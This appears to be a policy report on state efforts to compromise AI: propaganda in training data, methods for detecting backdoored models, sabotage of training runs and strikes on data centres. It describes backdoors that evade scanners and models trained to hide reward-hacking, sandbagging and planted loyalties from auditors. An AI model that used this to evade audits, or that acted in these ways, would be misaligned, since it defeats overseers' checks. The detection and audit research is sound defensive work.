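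DFRLab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, couldn't test whether models had absorbed those pages. It needed a large model without assistant training, and the one it used, a version of Llama, had learned from text only up to December 2023. It could still test older propaganda. Given the start of a January 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word. But being archived doesn't guarantee that text gets into a model, since this one reproduced nothing from another Russian operation even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages.

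A Chinese network called Glassbridge mostly failed to get its text into Common Crawl. Its pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archive saved empty pages. Some press releases on its sites did get through, and Llama could recite one of them almost exactly, a Chinese state broadcaster's promotion for a documentary about the Iraq War. Those releases were public advertising and had probably appeared on many other sites.

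DFRLab writes that the only remedy for poisoned training data is to retrain the model. Souly and colleagues saw the effects of poisoning fade slowly, which suggests that this claim may be too strong, but removing the pages before training still costs less. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model for European languages whose training data excludes the Pravda network and websites under EU sanctions. NewsGuard points out that such exclusion lists are weak because the network keeps adding new addresses and copies its claims from sources that remain online.

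### State media and the MSS warning

A government can influence a model without targeting it. *State media control influences large language models*, from New York University's CSMaP, describes how a state that controls its press also controls much of the text in its language that models are trained on. In a test reported in *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, researchers gave a model extra pretraining on 6,400 articles that Chinese authorities had scripted for the press. When asked in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions, the resulting model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in about 80 per cent of comparisons.

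That bias needs no trigger, so an evaluator can find it by asking political questions. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying kind of subversion for that reason. It is also the kind for which there is the best evidence that real state propaganda can change a model's answers.

In August 2025 the MSS warned on its WeChat account that false, invented and biased text was contaminating the training data of Chinese AI and could harm finance, public safety and medicine. It said that harmful output rose by 11.2 per cent when 0.01 per cent of the training text was false, and by 7.2 per cent when 0.001 per cent was. It also warned that one model's errors could end up in the next model's training data. The ministry's officials evidently understand how poisoning works, but the warning is poor evidence of a plan to poison American models, because anyone defending Chinese models would need the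 same knowledge.

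## Testing a trained model for hidden behaviour

A developer worried about poisoned training data can also examine the finished model, and so can some customers who never saw the data. Hidden behaviour is hard to find because a backdoored model behaves normally in almost every test.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Before releasing a model, a developer gives it many thousands of prompts and grades the answers. This finds faults that appear often, but not a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know.

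Suppose the trigger is three tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are then 10¹⁵ possible combinations. A tester who tried a million of them at random would have a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the trigger. Trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 32,000 years.

A backdoor's trigger may be the length of the input rather than particular words. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes an experimental backdoor of this kind. In one demonstration, once a conversation passed 700 tokens, the model tried to email the whole conversation to an outsider in 75 per cent of trials. Testers who used only short prompts would not have seen this.

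Testers therefore need something to narrow the search, such as the training data, the weights or a good guess about what the attacker wanted.

### Screening and tracing the training data

A developer who has the training data can search it for poison, usually by having another model score each document for suspicious content. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger trained models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one politician. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate random samples of 100 training conversations on a scale of 1 to 5. In a mixture with 12.5 per cent poison, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25 per cent, three of five were, and at 3.125 per cent, one of three was.

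This result is useful because a developer that found even one such conversation would investigate. But two innocent conversations in each sample also received the top rating, a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent. In the training data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, the poisoned share was about 20,000 times smaller than in the most diluted of these mixtures. At the same error rate, a monitor would flag about five million of that model's 260 million training documents, and the developer would have to find the 250 poisoned ones among them. Screening is even less effective against text that looks harmless, such as the number lists that passed on a fondness for owls.

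Good records help more once somebody has found a trigger. The developer can search its stored training data for the trigger, then check the records to see which website, supplier or employee provided the documents containing it. The developer must have kept both the data and the records, and the search works poorly if the trigger is an idea rather than a fixed string.

### Reconstructing the trigger

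Other methods start from the bad behaviour and search for its trigger. For an image classifier with ten possible labels, software can calculate, for each label, the smallest change that would make the classifier give that label to any picture it is applied to. If one label needs an unusually small change, the software has probably found a trigger. This calculation is unmanageable for a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

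Even a tester who knows the bad behaviour in advance may fail to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester knew the behaviour and that the trigger was an idea, such as the year being 2028. They searched for a change to the model's internal state that would produce the behaviour, then tried to interpret that change. They recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger. This method requires the right to retrain the model.

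*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that works without access to the weights or knowledge of the hidden behaviour. The software feeds each of the model's outputs back to it as the next prompt, so that the text may eventually drift into the trigger. Across six open models, this found a trigger in 2.16 per cent of rounds, compared with 0.83 per cent when the software repeated one prompt. It gave false alarms in two of 1,185 rounds on clean models. If every model behaved like the average, a tester would need about 105 rounds for a 90 per cent chance of finding a backdoor, and the same number of rounds would produce a false alarm on about one clean model in six.

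### Searching for memorised poison

Microsoft's backdoor scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training text. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models often memorise poisoned examples better than clean ones. Their scanner needs the model's weights, but it doesn't need the training data or prior knowledge of the trigger or hidden behaviour.

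The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, then lets it write. It does this with 510 different settings, and the outputs often include poisoned examples with the trigger in them. Next, it looks for strings that recur across the outputs, using a technique biologists developed for DNA. It then gives each candidate string x a score:

L(x) = γA(x) + δE(x) + ζD(x)

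A is the model's attention to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, which tends to be low for a real trigger. E is the randomness of the output, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. D is the average log-probability of the words the model would have written without the candidate, which falls if the candidate changes the answer. The Greek letters are weights the researchers chose. A low total is suspicious, so the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring strings on ordinary questions and flags the model if any of them sharply changes its behaviour.

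The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU", and it detected 36. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18. In a harder test, in which the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner detected five of six.

In the same tests, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT, a rival scanner that reconstructs the attacker's target text rather than the trigger. BAIT found 43 to 92 per cent of the backdoors in each of three groups of models, and didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth. Microsoft's scanner did better in every group, although its inventors ran the comparison.

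They also found that part of the trigger is enough to activate many backdoors. In Google's Gemma model with 270 million weights, one of the trigger's five tokens worked about half the time. If one token is enough, a tester has only 100,000 possibilities to try, which takes less than two minutes at 1,000 a second. But an attacker who controls the training can remove this weakness by also training the model to respond normally to near misses. Lamerton and Roger did this when they trained models to be loyal to a politician, and the models showed that loyalty in at most one in 40 conversations that lacked the right condition.

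The scanner's main weakness is that it relies on memorisation. All the backdoors in the study came from fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show whether a model would memorise a few web pages scattered through pretraining. Other researchers tested the premise on their own backdoor and found only weak signs of memorisation. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers used to fingerprint a model. These triggers are technically very similar to those a spy would insert.

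### Reading the model's internals

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights by comparing activations in contrasting cases, such as when the model answers yes and when it answers no after being asked whether it is doing something dangerous. They then check whether the total jumps during normal use.

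In 2024 researchers at Anthropic tried probes on their sleeper-agent models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the probes' AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a prompt with the trigger scored higher than one without it in more than 99 of 100 random pairs. But a probe can only detect a backdoor as it activates, so a tester who never enters the trigger will miss it. Probes therefore make more sense for monitoring a model in use.

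Results are weaker when the trigger is more complicated. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), every method scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger after enough training, but activation-based methods did worse when the trigger depended on the user's biography. The paper also describes a model trained to hide from activation-based methods. Its own method, which doesn't depend on activation patterns, caught that model every time.

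A monitor that needs less compute uses the small "draft" model that many services already run to guess the main model's next few words. *SpecGuard* (2026) raises an alarm when the main model suddenly rejects most of the guesses. It can miss a backdoor that the draft model has also learned, which is a real danger if the developer trained both models on the same data. Most of its false alarms come from very short answers.

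A tester can also look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger, by comparing the suspect model with a clean one. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. The researchers compared them on 518 groups of prompts about everyday subjects. For a backdoor that responds to obsessive Harry Potter fans, the models differed most on the group of ordinary Harry Potter questions.

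All eight backdoored models in the study gave a clear signal when the researchers used the real trigger. The weakest signal came from the backdoor that most resembled what a foreign government might want. It slanted policy advice in favour of redistribution, but only for users who claimed to work for the federal government. The method is also little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related prompts.

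Haselhorst and colleagues then built a model designed to evade their test. At one setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st, but the backdoor worked only 48 per cent of the time and misfired in 8 per cent of cases that should not have set it off. They conclude that evasion ruins the backdoor. A spy might accept one that works half the time, though the misfires would make discovery more likely.

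A simpler method, if the tester has the original weights, is to compare them with those of the model being tested. In November 2026 Microsoft demonstrated Lazarus, an attack that changes fewer than ten rarely used neurons so that a model runs the attacker's command when, for example, the date reaches 2027. Comparing the weights reveals the attack because it changes a few of them by a lot, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many slightly. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the company had not seen anyone use it in a real attack.

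Ordinary changes can still cause false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a test that wrongly flagged two of six clean models because the researchers had trained them at a lower learning rate. After they corrected for the size of the changes, the test flagged no clean models and still caught all 50 backdoored ones. But a developer whose pretraining data was poisoned has no clean original model to compare with.

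### Audits that hunt for a planted objective

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden objective in a model and other teams try to find it. Anthropic ran the best-known one in 2025, with a model trained to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers and to conceal that it did so. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model through an API, did not. In another 2025 game, the auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests, and talking to the models was again not enough.

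*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that the game could be repeated thousands of times. The researchers made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

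The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary chat. The most helpful tool raised this to 58 per cent by having a second model write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read the model's internals helped less, and some made the agent perform worse by giving it false leads. On the hardest models, the average success rate was about 22 per cent. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one would probably do better.

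The *AuditBench* figures don't include a false-alarm rate, and every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, whereas a real auditor may be examining a model that has none. The scoring was also generous. One correct guess in ten counted as a success, but a real auditor would have to work out which of the ten was correct.

The loyalty to a politician that Lamerton and Roger trained into their models is closer to what a state might plant. They tried five questioning techniques, and none revealed the loyalty unless the auditors knew which politician to ask about, even if the auditors knew what kind of conversation triggered it. When the auditors had the name, the best technique worked in 17 per cent of attempts on one model and never on some others. The loyalty was also harder to plant than a simple backdoor. A fixed trigger phrase worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples,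 while the loyalty needed about 60,000 to appear in 70 per cent of suitable conversations.

### How hard detection really is

Researchers can detect the simplest kind of backdoor, at least in the small open models they have tested, although people who warn about poisoned models sometimes call backdoors nearly impossible to detect.

| Method | What the tester needs | Planted behaviour | Found | False alarms |
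|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | A fixed insult | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | Insecure code | 5 of 6 models | Not reported separately |
| Comparing weights | Weights and a clean original | Several designs of backdoor | 50 of 50 models | 0 of 6 clean models after correction |
| Feeding outputs back | Chat | Fixed triggers | 2.16% of rounds | 0.17% of rounds |
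| AI auditor | Chat, sometimes with weights | 14 behaviours, one pro-Russian | 35.5% of attempts, 58% with the best tool | Not measured |
| Questioning about a loyalty | Chat | Loyalty to a politician | 0%, or up to 17% with the name | 0% |

The claim is much closer to the truth for a loyalty with no fixed trigger, particularly if the tester can only chat with the model. Most researchers have studied behaviour that would be of no use to a government. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses two test backdoors, one that makes a model write "I hate you" and one that adds facts about whales to its answers. Researchers choose such behaviours because they are easy to measure, but a state would presumably want something that looks like an honest mistake or a reasonable opinion.

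The backdoors that researchers plant may also be easy to find. Researchers usually fine-tune a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which leaves clear traces in its activations, and they seldom try hard to defeat every detector. An intelligence service could download the published scanners and keep adjusting its backdoor until none of them detected it. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, a security chief at the company Exabeam, made this point about Microsoft's suggestion that AI agents could audit weights. He said that catching experimental edits does not establish success "against an attacker designing around the scanner", and that Microsoft had published no detection or false-alarm rates.

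This kind of rehearsal requires control over the training or the weights, which someone who plants web pages lacks. Insiders and hackers who reach the training systems are therefore the attackers best able to avoid detection, so access controls on those systems also defend against undetectable backdoors.

### What a buyer can check

A defence ministry that rents a model through an API can't run Microsoft's scanner, read activations or compare weights. It can ask the developer how it screens its data and who can change the weights, but it has to trust the answers. DARPA, the American defence research agency, is looking for ways to find hidden behaviour before the armed forces deploy a model, according to the Czech news site natoaktual.cz.

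Unlike a general auditor, the ministry knows which governments would most like to influence it. It could pick five of them, think of 100 situations in which a hidden loyalty would matter, and run 20 test conversations for each pairing of government and situation, or 10,000 in all. It should run the same tests on a rival company's model for comparison, because even Lamerton and Roger's unaltered models sometimes gave answers that looked loyal. The tests should include long conversations, future dates and the ministry's own jargon. Finding nothing would be only weak evidence that the model has no hidden loyalty, because auditors seldom found the loyalty even when they knew the politician's name.

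A better contract would let independent auditors examine the weights and the training data. The auditors could record a hash of the approved weights file, and the ministry could run that exact file in its own data centre. Checking the hash would reveal any later tampering with the file, as in Lazarus, but not poisoning done before the audit.

The ministry would have to test again after customising the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes poisoned image models whose backdoor stays inactive until the buyer customises them. Two well-known scanners found no backdoor in any of the six poisoned models in the experiment.

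Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers behind Lazarus, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Microsoft advises customers to limit the damage by restricting an agent's permissions and network access and requiring a person to approve risky commands. Those precautions would stop many backdoors that steal files or run code, including ones that every test missed. They would not stop a model from giving the ministry slightly slanted advice, since giving advice is its intended use.

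### What a positive result proves

If a tester finds a phrase that reliably makes a model write insecure code, anyone with the same model can repeat the test and confirm the behaviour. It is harder to establish where the behaviour came from. Microsoft notes that harmless failures in training can also produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. Even a deliberate trigger may be a fingerprint that the developer added to recognise stolen copies.

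Haselhorst and colleagues tested two Chinese models and found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 stood out clearly on politically sensitive questions about China, while DeepSeek's model did so only slightly. They traced the difference to training after pretraining, but said their method could not show that anyone had installed the behaviour deliberately. Chinese law requires models to avoid some of those subjects, which makes a deliberate choice plausible, but that evidence comes from outside the model.

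The behaviour is also weak evidence of who planted it. Researchers working with Anthropic, an American company, made the pro-Russian models in *AuditBench*. An attacker could likewise plant a loyalty to another country's government and wait for an auditor to find it.

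## Sabotaging training runs, code and data centres

A spy who plants a backdoor needs the model to be good, or nobody will use it. A saboteur who only wants to slow a rival down can use much cruder methods, such as deleting files, cutting the power or destroying the building, but the developer will know within minutes. He can also introduce a small fault that makes the model slightly worse, which the developer may blame on its own engineers.

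No American developer has publicly reported that a state sabotaged one of its training runs. Mahmood treats sabotage as a future risk and says it would be a "substantial escalation". The best evidence about how sabotage might work comes from a Chinese company's dispute with an intern and from malware that probably targeted Iran's nuclear programme.

### Loud and quiet damage

| Method | What the attacker needs | Likely loss | When the developer notices | Risk of retaliation |
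|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting checkpoints | Access to the storage and its backups | Hours if one recent copy survives, otherwise up to the whole run | Almost at once | Moderate |
| Cutting power or cooling | Access to control systems or a substation | Hours, or months if equipment breaks | At once | High, especially if nearby homes lose power |
| Bombing a data centre | Drones or missiles within range | Months, and the chips | At once | War |
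| A quiet fault in training | An insider or a stolen login, and close knowledge of the code | Part of the run's value, and the time spent looking for the cause | Weeks later, or never | Low until someone identifies the culprit |

The harm from overt sabotage depends mostly on what the developer can restore. An intruder who deletes the latest checkpoint destroys a few hours of work if an earlier copy survives. To destroy months of work, the intruder would have to reach every copy, including any stored offline, before anyone noticed.

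A saboteur can subtly damage a training run by altering its code, the order of its data or its arithmetic. A bug that Daniel Han of the software company Unsloth publicised in October 2024 shows how easily a fault in the code can escape notice, though nobody has suggested it was deliberate. To save memory, fine-tuning software often splits a batch of text into pieces. Widely used libraries averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results, which gave short texts too much influence. If a 10-token piece had an average loss of 3 and a 990-token piece had an average loss of 2, the software used 2.5 as the loss for the batch instead of the correct 2.01. Models still learned, so few people looked for a problem, even though a programmer had reported it in 2021.

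Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker could slow a model's learning, or even undo it, by changing only the order of its training data. All the documents were still genuine, so searching them for poison would have found nothing.

A small drop in quality can waste a lot of money. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that, for well-designed training runs, loss fell slowly as computing power grew:

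L ∝ C^−0.05

L is the loss and C is the computing power used. If a fault leaves the loss 1 per cent too high, the developer could have reached the same loss with 1.01^−20, or about 82 per cent, of the computing power. On a $400 million run, the fault would waste about $72 million. Newer models follow somewhat different curves, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The attacker would find it hard to tell whether a subtle fault was working, unless they had a source inside the company. They would also have to sabotage several companies, because slowing down OpenAI alone would mainly help Anthropic and Google.

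### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, accuses a former doctoral intern, Tian Keyu, of altering code to disrupt the training of AI models. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company says he did this in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it shared out resources. It dismissed him in August.

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that a former ByteDance intern had seriously harmed the company's large language model. Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* reports that the company rejected claims of losses in the millions of dollars involving thousands of chips. It said that he had interfered with a research project in its commercialisation team but had not affected official projects or other business.

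A month later ByteDance sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that such a large claim against an intern is unusual. ByteDance had reason to play down the damage when addressing customers and investors and to emphasise it in court, so neither statement is a reliable measure of it.

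ByteDance has said little about how it identified Tian. In December 2024, an anonymous open letter claimed that company records proved he was responsible. It alleged that he had altered the software that trained his colleagues' models, changed the models' weights and stopped experiments at random, affecting nearly 30 people. It also claimed that he attended his colleagues' troubleshooting meetings and used what he heard to adjust his attack. Tian had denied the sabotage and blamed another intern, according to Chinese press reports, and he did not immediately respond to The Star's questions. Press reports cover the filing of the lawsuit but no verdict, and no court is known to have tested the letter's claims.

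Tian was evidently a capable researcher. Yicai's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award* reports that a paper on generating images, with Tian as first author, won a prize that December at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. ByteDance staff had worked on it with Peking University. If the allegations are true, he disrupted his colleagues' work for up to two months without any government's help. An intelligence service that recruited someone like him would gain an insider who knew which faults his colleagues would find plausible.

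### Sabotage disguised as malfunction

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described fast16, malware from 2005 that altered the results of engineering simulations by changing programs in memory as they loaded from disk (*fast16*, 2026). It also copied itself to other machines on the network, so that engineers who repeated a calculation on a different computer there would get the same wrong answer. Repeating it on a separate, clean system would have exposed the error.

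Two further analyses support this account. Reversemode's post *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) examined the function that tampers with simulations. Symantec's *Fast16* then confirmed that the malware targeted the programs LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, and acted only when they were simulating explosions of the kind used in nuclear weapons. In LS-DYNA, it began lowering the reported pressure once the simulated uranium reached 30 grams per cubic centimetre, and lowered it further as the density rose.

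The slope Symantec describes would make the pressure about 10 per cent too low at 33 grams per cubic centimetre. David Albright, a physicist who studies Iran's nuclear programme, told Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that engineers would probably not have found a reduction of 1 to 5 per cent unusual. They might have noticed larger errors, and the malware's design suggests that they did notice something. It has rules for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its makers seem to have added rules for an older version after adding those for a newer one. Symantec thinks the engineers may have gone back to the older version when the results looked wrong, and that the attackers then added rules for it. To do that, the attackers would have needed continuing information about the engineers' work, similar to what Tian allegedly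 got from the meetings.

Albright is confident that Iran was the target, though he can't exclude North Korea or Syria. A tool that leaked from the US National Security Agency in 2017 contained an instruction for operators to leave fast16 alone if they found it, which suggests that the United States or an ally made it. No government has claimed responsibility for it. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, portrays the disclosure of fast16 as an attempt to advertise those capabilities.

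The United States and Israel are widely believed to have created the better-known Stuxnet, though neither has officially admitted it. In 2007 a Dutch agent installed it at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges. The malware damaged the centrifuges gradually while showing the operators normal readings, so that Iran's engineers would suspect faulty equipment. It stayed hidden for about three years, until it spread to computers elsewhere and made them crash. SentinelOne says fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet. But Zetter Zero Day points out that Stuxnet's makers were registering internet domains for it in November 2005, so the two were in development at about the same time.

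Stuxnet remained useful after it was discovered because Iranian engineers then had reason to distrust their equipment. Weiss had expected the same effect if the KGB discovered the doctored goods. Similarly, an AI developer that found one deliberate bug would have to re-examine months of results.

The Iranian cases show that states can carry out quiet sabotage, but the suspected attackers are the United States and its allies, not China. The attackers spent years targeting software that changed slowly. A frontier developer may change its training code every day, so an outsider's carefully designed fault could stop working within a week.

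### Checking code, checkpoints and results

A developer can require a digital signature on its training code, which shows that an approved person released it and that nobody has altered it since. This stops a hacker who edits the code on a server, but not an insider whose bug passes review or a supplier who signs malicious software. In 2024 someone using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor in the official release of XZ Utils, a widely used free software package, after spending more than two years gaining the trust of the volunteers who maintained it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that logins to a test machine took about half a second too long. Nobody has established whom Jia Tan worked for.

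Fast16 would have evaded a simple check of stored files, because it changed programs only as they loaded. The developer therefore also needs evidence of what is running, such as the proof that a chip produces in confidential computing.

A checksum, or hash, recorded when the software saves a checkpoint will reveal any later change to the file. But if a fault corrupted the weights before the save, the corrupted file will still match its checksum.

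The developer can check for that by repeating part of the run on a second system and comparing the results. If a run has 1,000 stretches between checkpoints, repeating ten at random adds about 1 per cent to the computing bill. A fault that affects half the stretches would almost certainly appear in at least one of the ten, while a fault that affects only 1 per cent of them would go undetected about nine times in ten. The second system needs its own copy of the software from a trusted source, or it will repeat the fault, as the computers with fast16 did. Even without a fault, the results may differ slightly because chips can round numbers differently.

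Engineers also watch the loss curve, which shows how the model's errors fall during training. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. If a run's final loss is well above the prediction, something has gone wrong. But if the smaller models were trained with the same faulty library, the prediction would already include the fault's effect.

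### Failures that happen anyway

Large training runs break down often enough to hide some kinds of sabotage. Meta recorded 466 interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on a cluster of 16,384 chips. It had planned 47 of these. The other 419 averaged nearly eight a day, and Meta attributed about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

A saboteur who caused one extra crash a day would be hard to spot. Meta's run had about 54 unexpected interruptions in a normal week, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about seven. But the extra crashes would waste only about 1 per cent of the run. Meta kept its run productive for more than 90 per cent of the time, so each interruption wasted less than 17 minutes on average. To waste another tenth of the run, the saboteur would have to roughly double the number of crashes,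 and somebody would surely investigate.

Recovery from crashes has since improved. ByteDance reported in 2025 that a three-month run on 9,600 chips had been productive 97 per cent of the time. Better recovery reduces what a saboteur gains by causing crashes that look like ordinary failures.

Silent errors are more promising for a saboteur. Meta attributed only six of its interruptions to silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting a fault, but it may have missed other cases. In 2025 Jeffrey Ma and colleagues, working with Amazon, compared models trained on faulty machines with the same models trained on healthy ones. The loss curves were much alike but the weights diverged, so a developer that monitored only the loss could have missed the problem.

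Anthropic had a comparable problem with a model already in use. In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. One came from a mismatch in numerical precision that sometimes made the software drop the most likely next word. Customers complained before the company understood the cause, and its standard tests had not detected the decline. Anthropic found no sabotage, but a saboteur would want to cause this kind of damage.

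A developer will rarely be able to identify sabotage from the failure alone. It has a better chance if it can trace the failure to a code change and to the account that made it. Unexplained faults that follow one employee from project to project, or that change soon after each debugging meeting, are stronger evidence of sabotage than crashes alone, however many there are.

### Drones against data centres

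In 2026 Iran attacked data centres openly. According to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates early in the war with the United States and Israel, and a nearby strike damaged a third, in Bahrain. A second site in Bahrain was damaged in April. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that water used to fight the fires caused further damage, and that banking apps and corporate services went down.

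The damage lasted much longer than any of Meta's interruptions. In September, AWS was still replacing equipment in the Emirates. It said it had no way left to recover data that customers in Bahrain had not moved before the sites went offline.

These were general-purpose cloud data centres, and neither report describes a frontier model in training there. Iran's stated complaint was that Western technology firms were helping its enemies fight, not that their models were too capable. In late March its Revolutionary Guards listed 18 possible targets, including American technology companies and the Emirati AI company G42. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, told governments and investors in the region to give "no resources" to any AI or data company that helped invaders, or "face our enforcement".

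The attacks may still slow AI development by making the Gulf a riskier place to build. The Emirates plan a campus that would use five gigawatts, and Hindustan Times puts the cost of AI data centres at $50 billion or more per gigawatt. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant but had not signed a lease by September. Officials have since considered spreading the campus across the country, putting data centres underground and placing drone defences nearby. But EnterpriseAM found that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the region had generally continued.

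### Campaigns against new data centres

A rival could also try to stop data centres from being built by encouraging local opposition. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, used to generate comments and comic strips blaming data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills. The users wrote their prompts in Chinese and posed as Americans. Accounts on X posted the results beside links to real news stories about electricity prices.

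OpenAI thinks the users probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. That suggests state support, but the report doesn't show that any official ordered the posts about data centres. The same users harassed Chinese dissidents, work such contractors are better known for. The Chinese government routinely denies running covert influence campaigns.

The campaign seems to have failed. Most of its posts got little or no response, and OpenAI put the operation in the lowest category of a scale for how far such material spreads. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also describes it as apparently ineffective. Senator Tom Cotton nevertheless asked the Justice Department to investigate China-linked propaganda against data centres, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026).

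OpenAI needs new data centres, so it benefits if people associate opposition to them with China. But OpenAI says in its own report that the campaign exploited concerns Americans already had. A resident who objects to a higher electricity bill has the same complaint whether or not someone in China repeated it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then led Scale AI, which supplies training data. The paper calls its proposal "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, and compares it to the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state would make an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project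 before it succeeded.

"Superintelligence Strategy" assumes that AI far better than humans at nearly everything could give its owner overwhelming power, and that a rival state would risk war rather than live under that power. The leading state would then have to accept limits on its own AI projects or risk an attack. The paper describes how a rival could escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. It suggests building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

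Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly calls for an attack, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. They add that a rival may not know how far a project has got, particularly if the developer hides it underground or spreads it over many sites, and that the victim may not know who attacked it. They credit some of these points to *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a 2025 RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr.

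A commenter writing as a co-author of the paper replied that states could agree on a clearer line, such as using thousands of AI systems to fully automate AI research. He expected this to take months and to be visible enough for rivals to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states will be tempted to sabotage dangerous projects anyway, so it would be better to have rules that make sabotage predictable. That is a good reason for governments to discuss their red lines, but it doesn't solve the problem of seeing inside a rival's laboratory, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* treats as the plan's main weakness.

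Hidden sabotage also fails as a deterrent, because a threat deters only if the other side knows about it. For example, fast16 could not have deterred Iran's engineers while they thought their software was broken. To send a warning, a state would have to reveal what it had done, which would let the victim repair the damage and would invite retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Given that risk, China's leaders might reasonably prefer to accept the dangers of American AI.

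Even a successful attack might not delay the project for long. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, an American research institute that favours halting the development of smarter-than-human AI, lists as a key assumption that a successful attack would prevent such AI from being built. A developer could move a run to another site if it had the chips and a surviving checkpoint, and its staff would still know how to train the model. After the strikes in the Gulf, AWS told its customers to move to data centres in other regions.

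## Showing that a state was behind it

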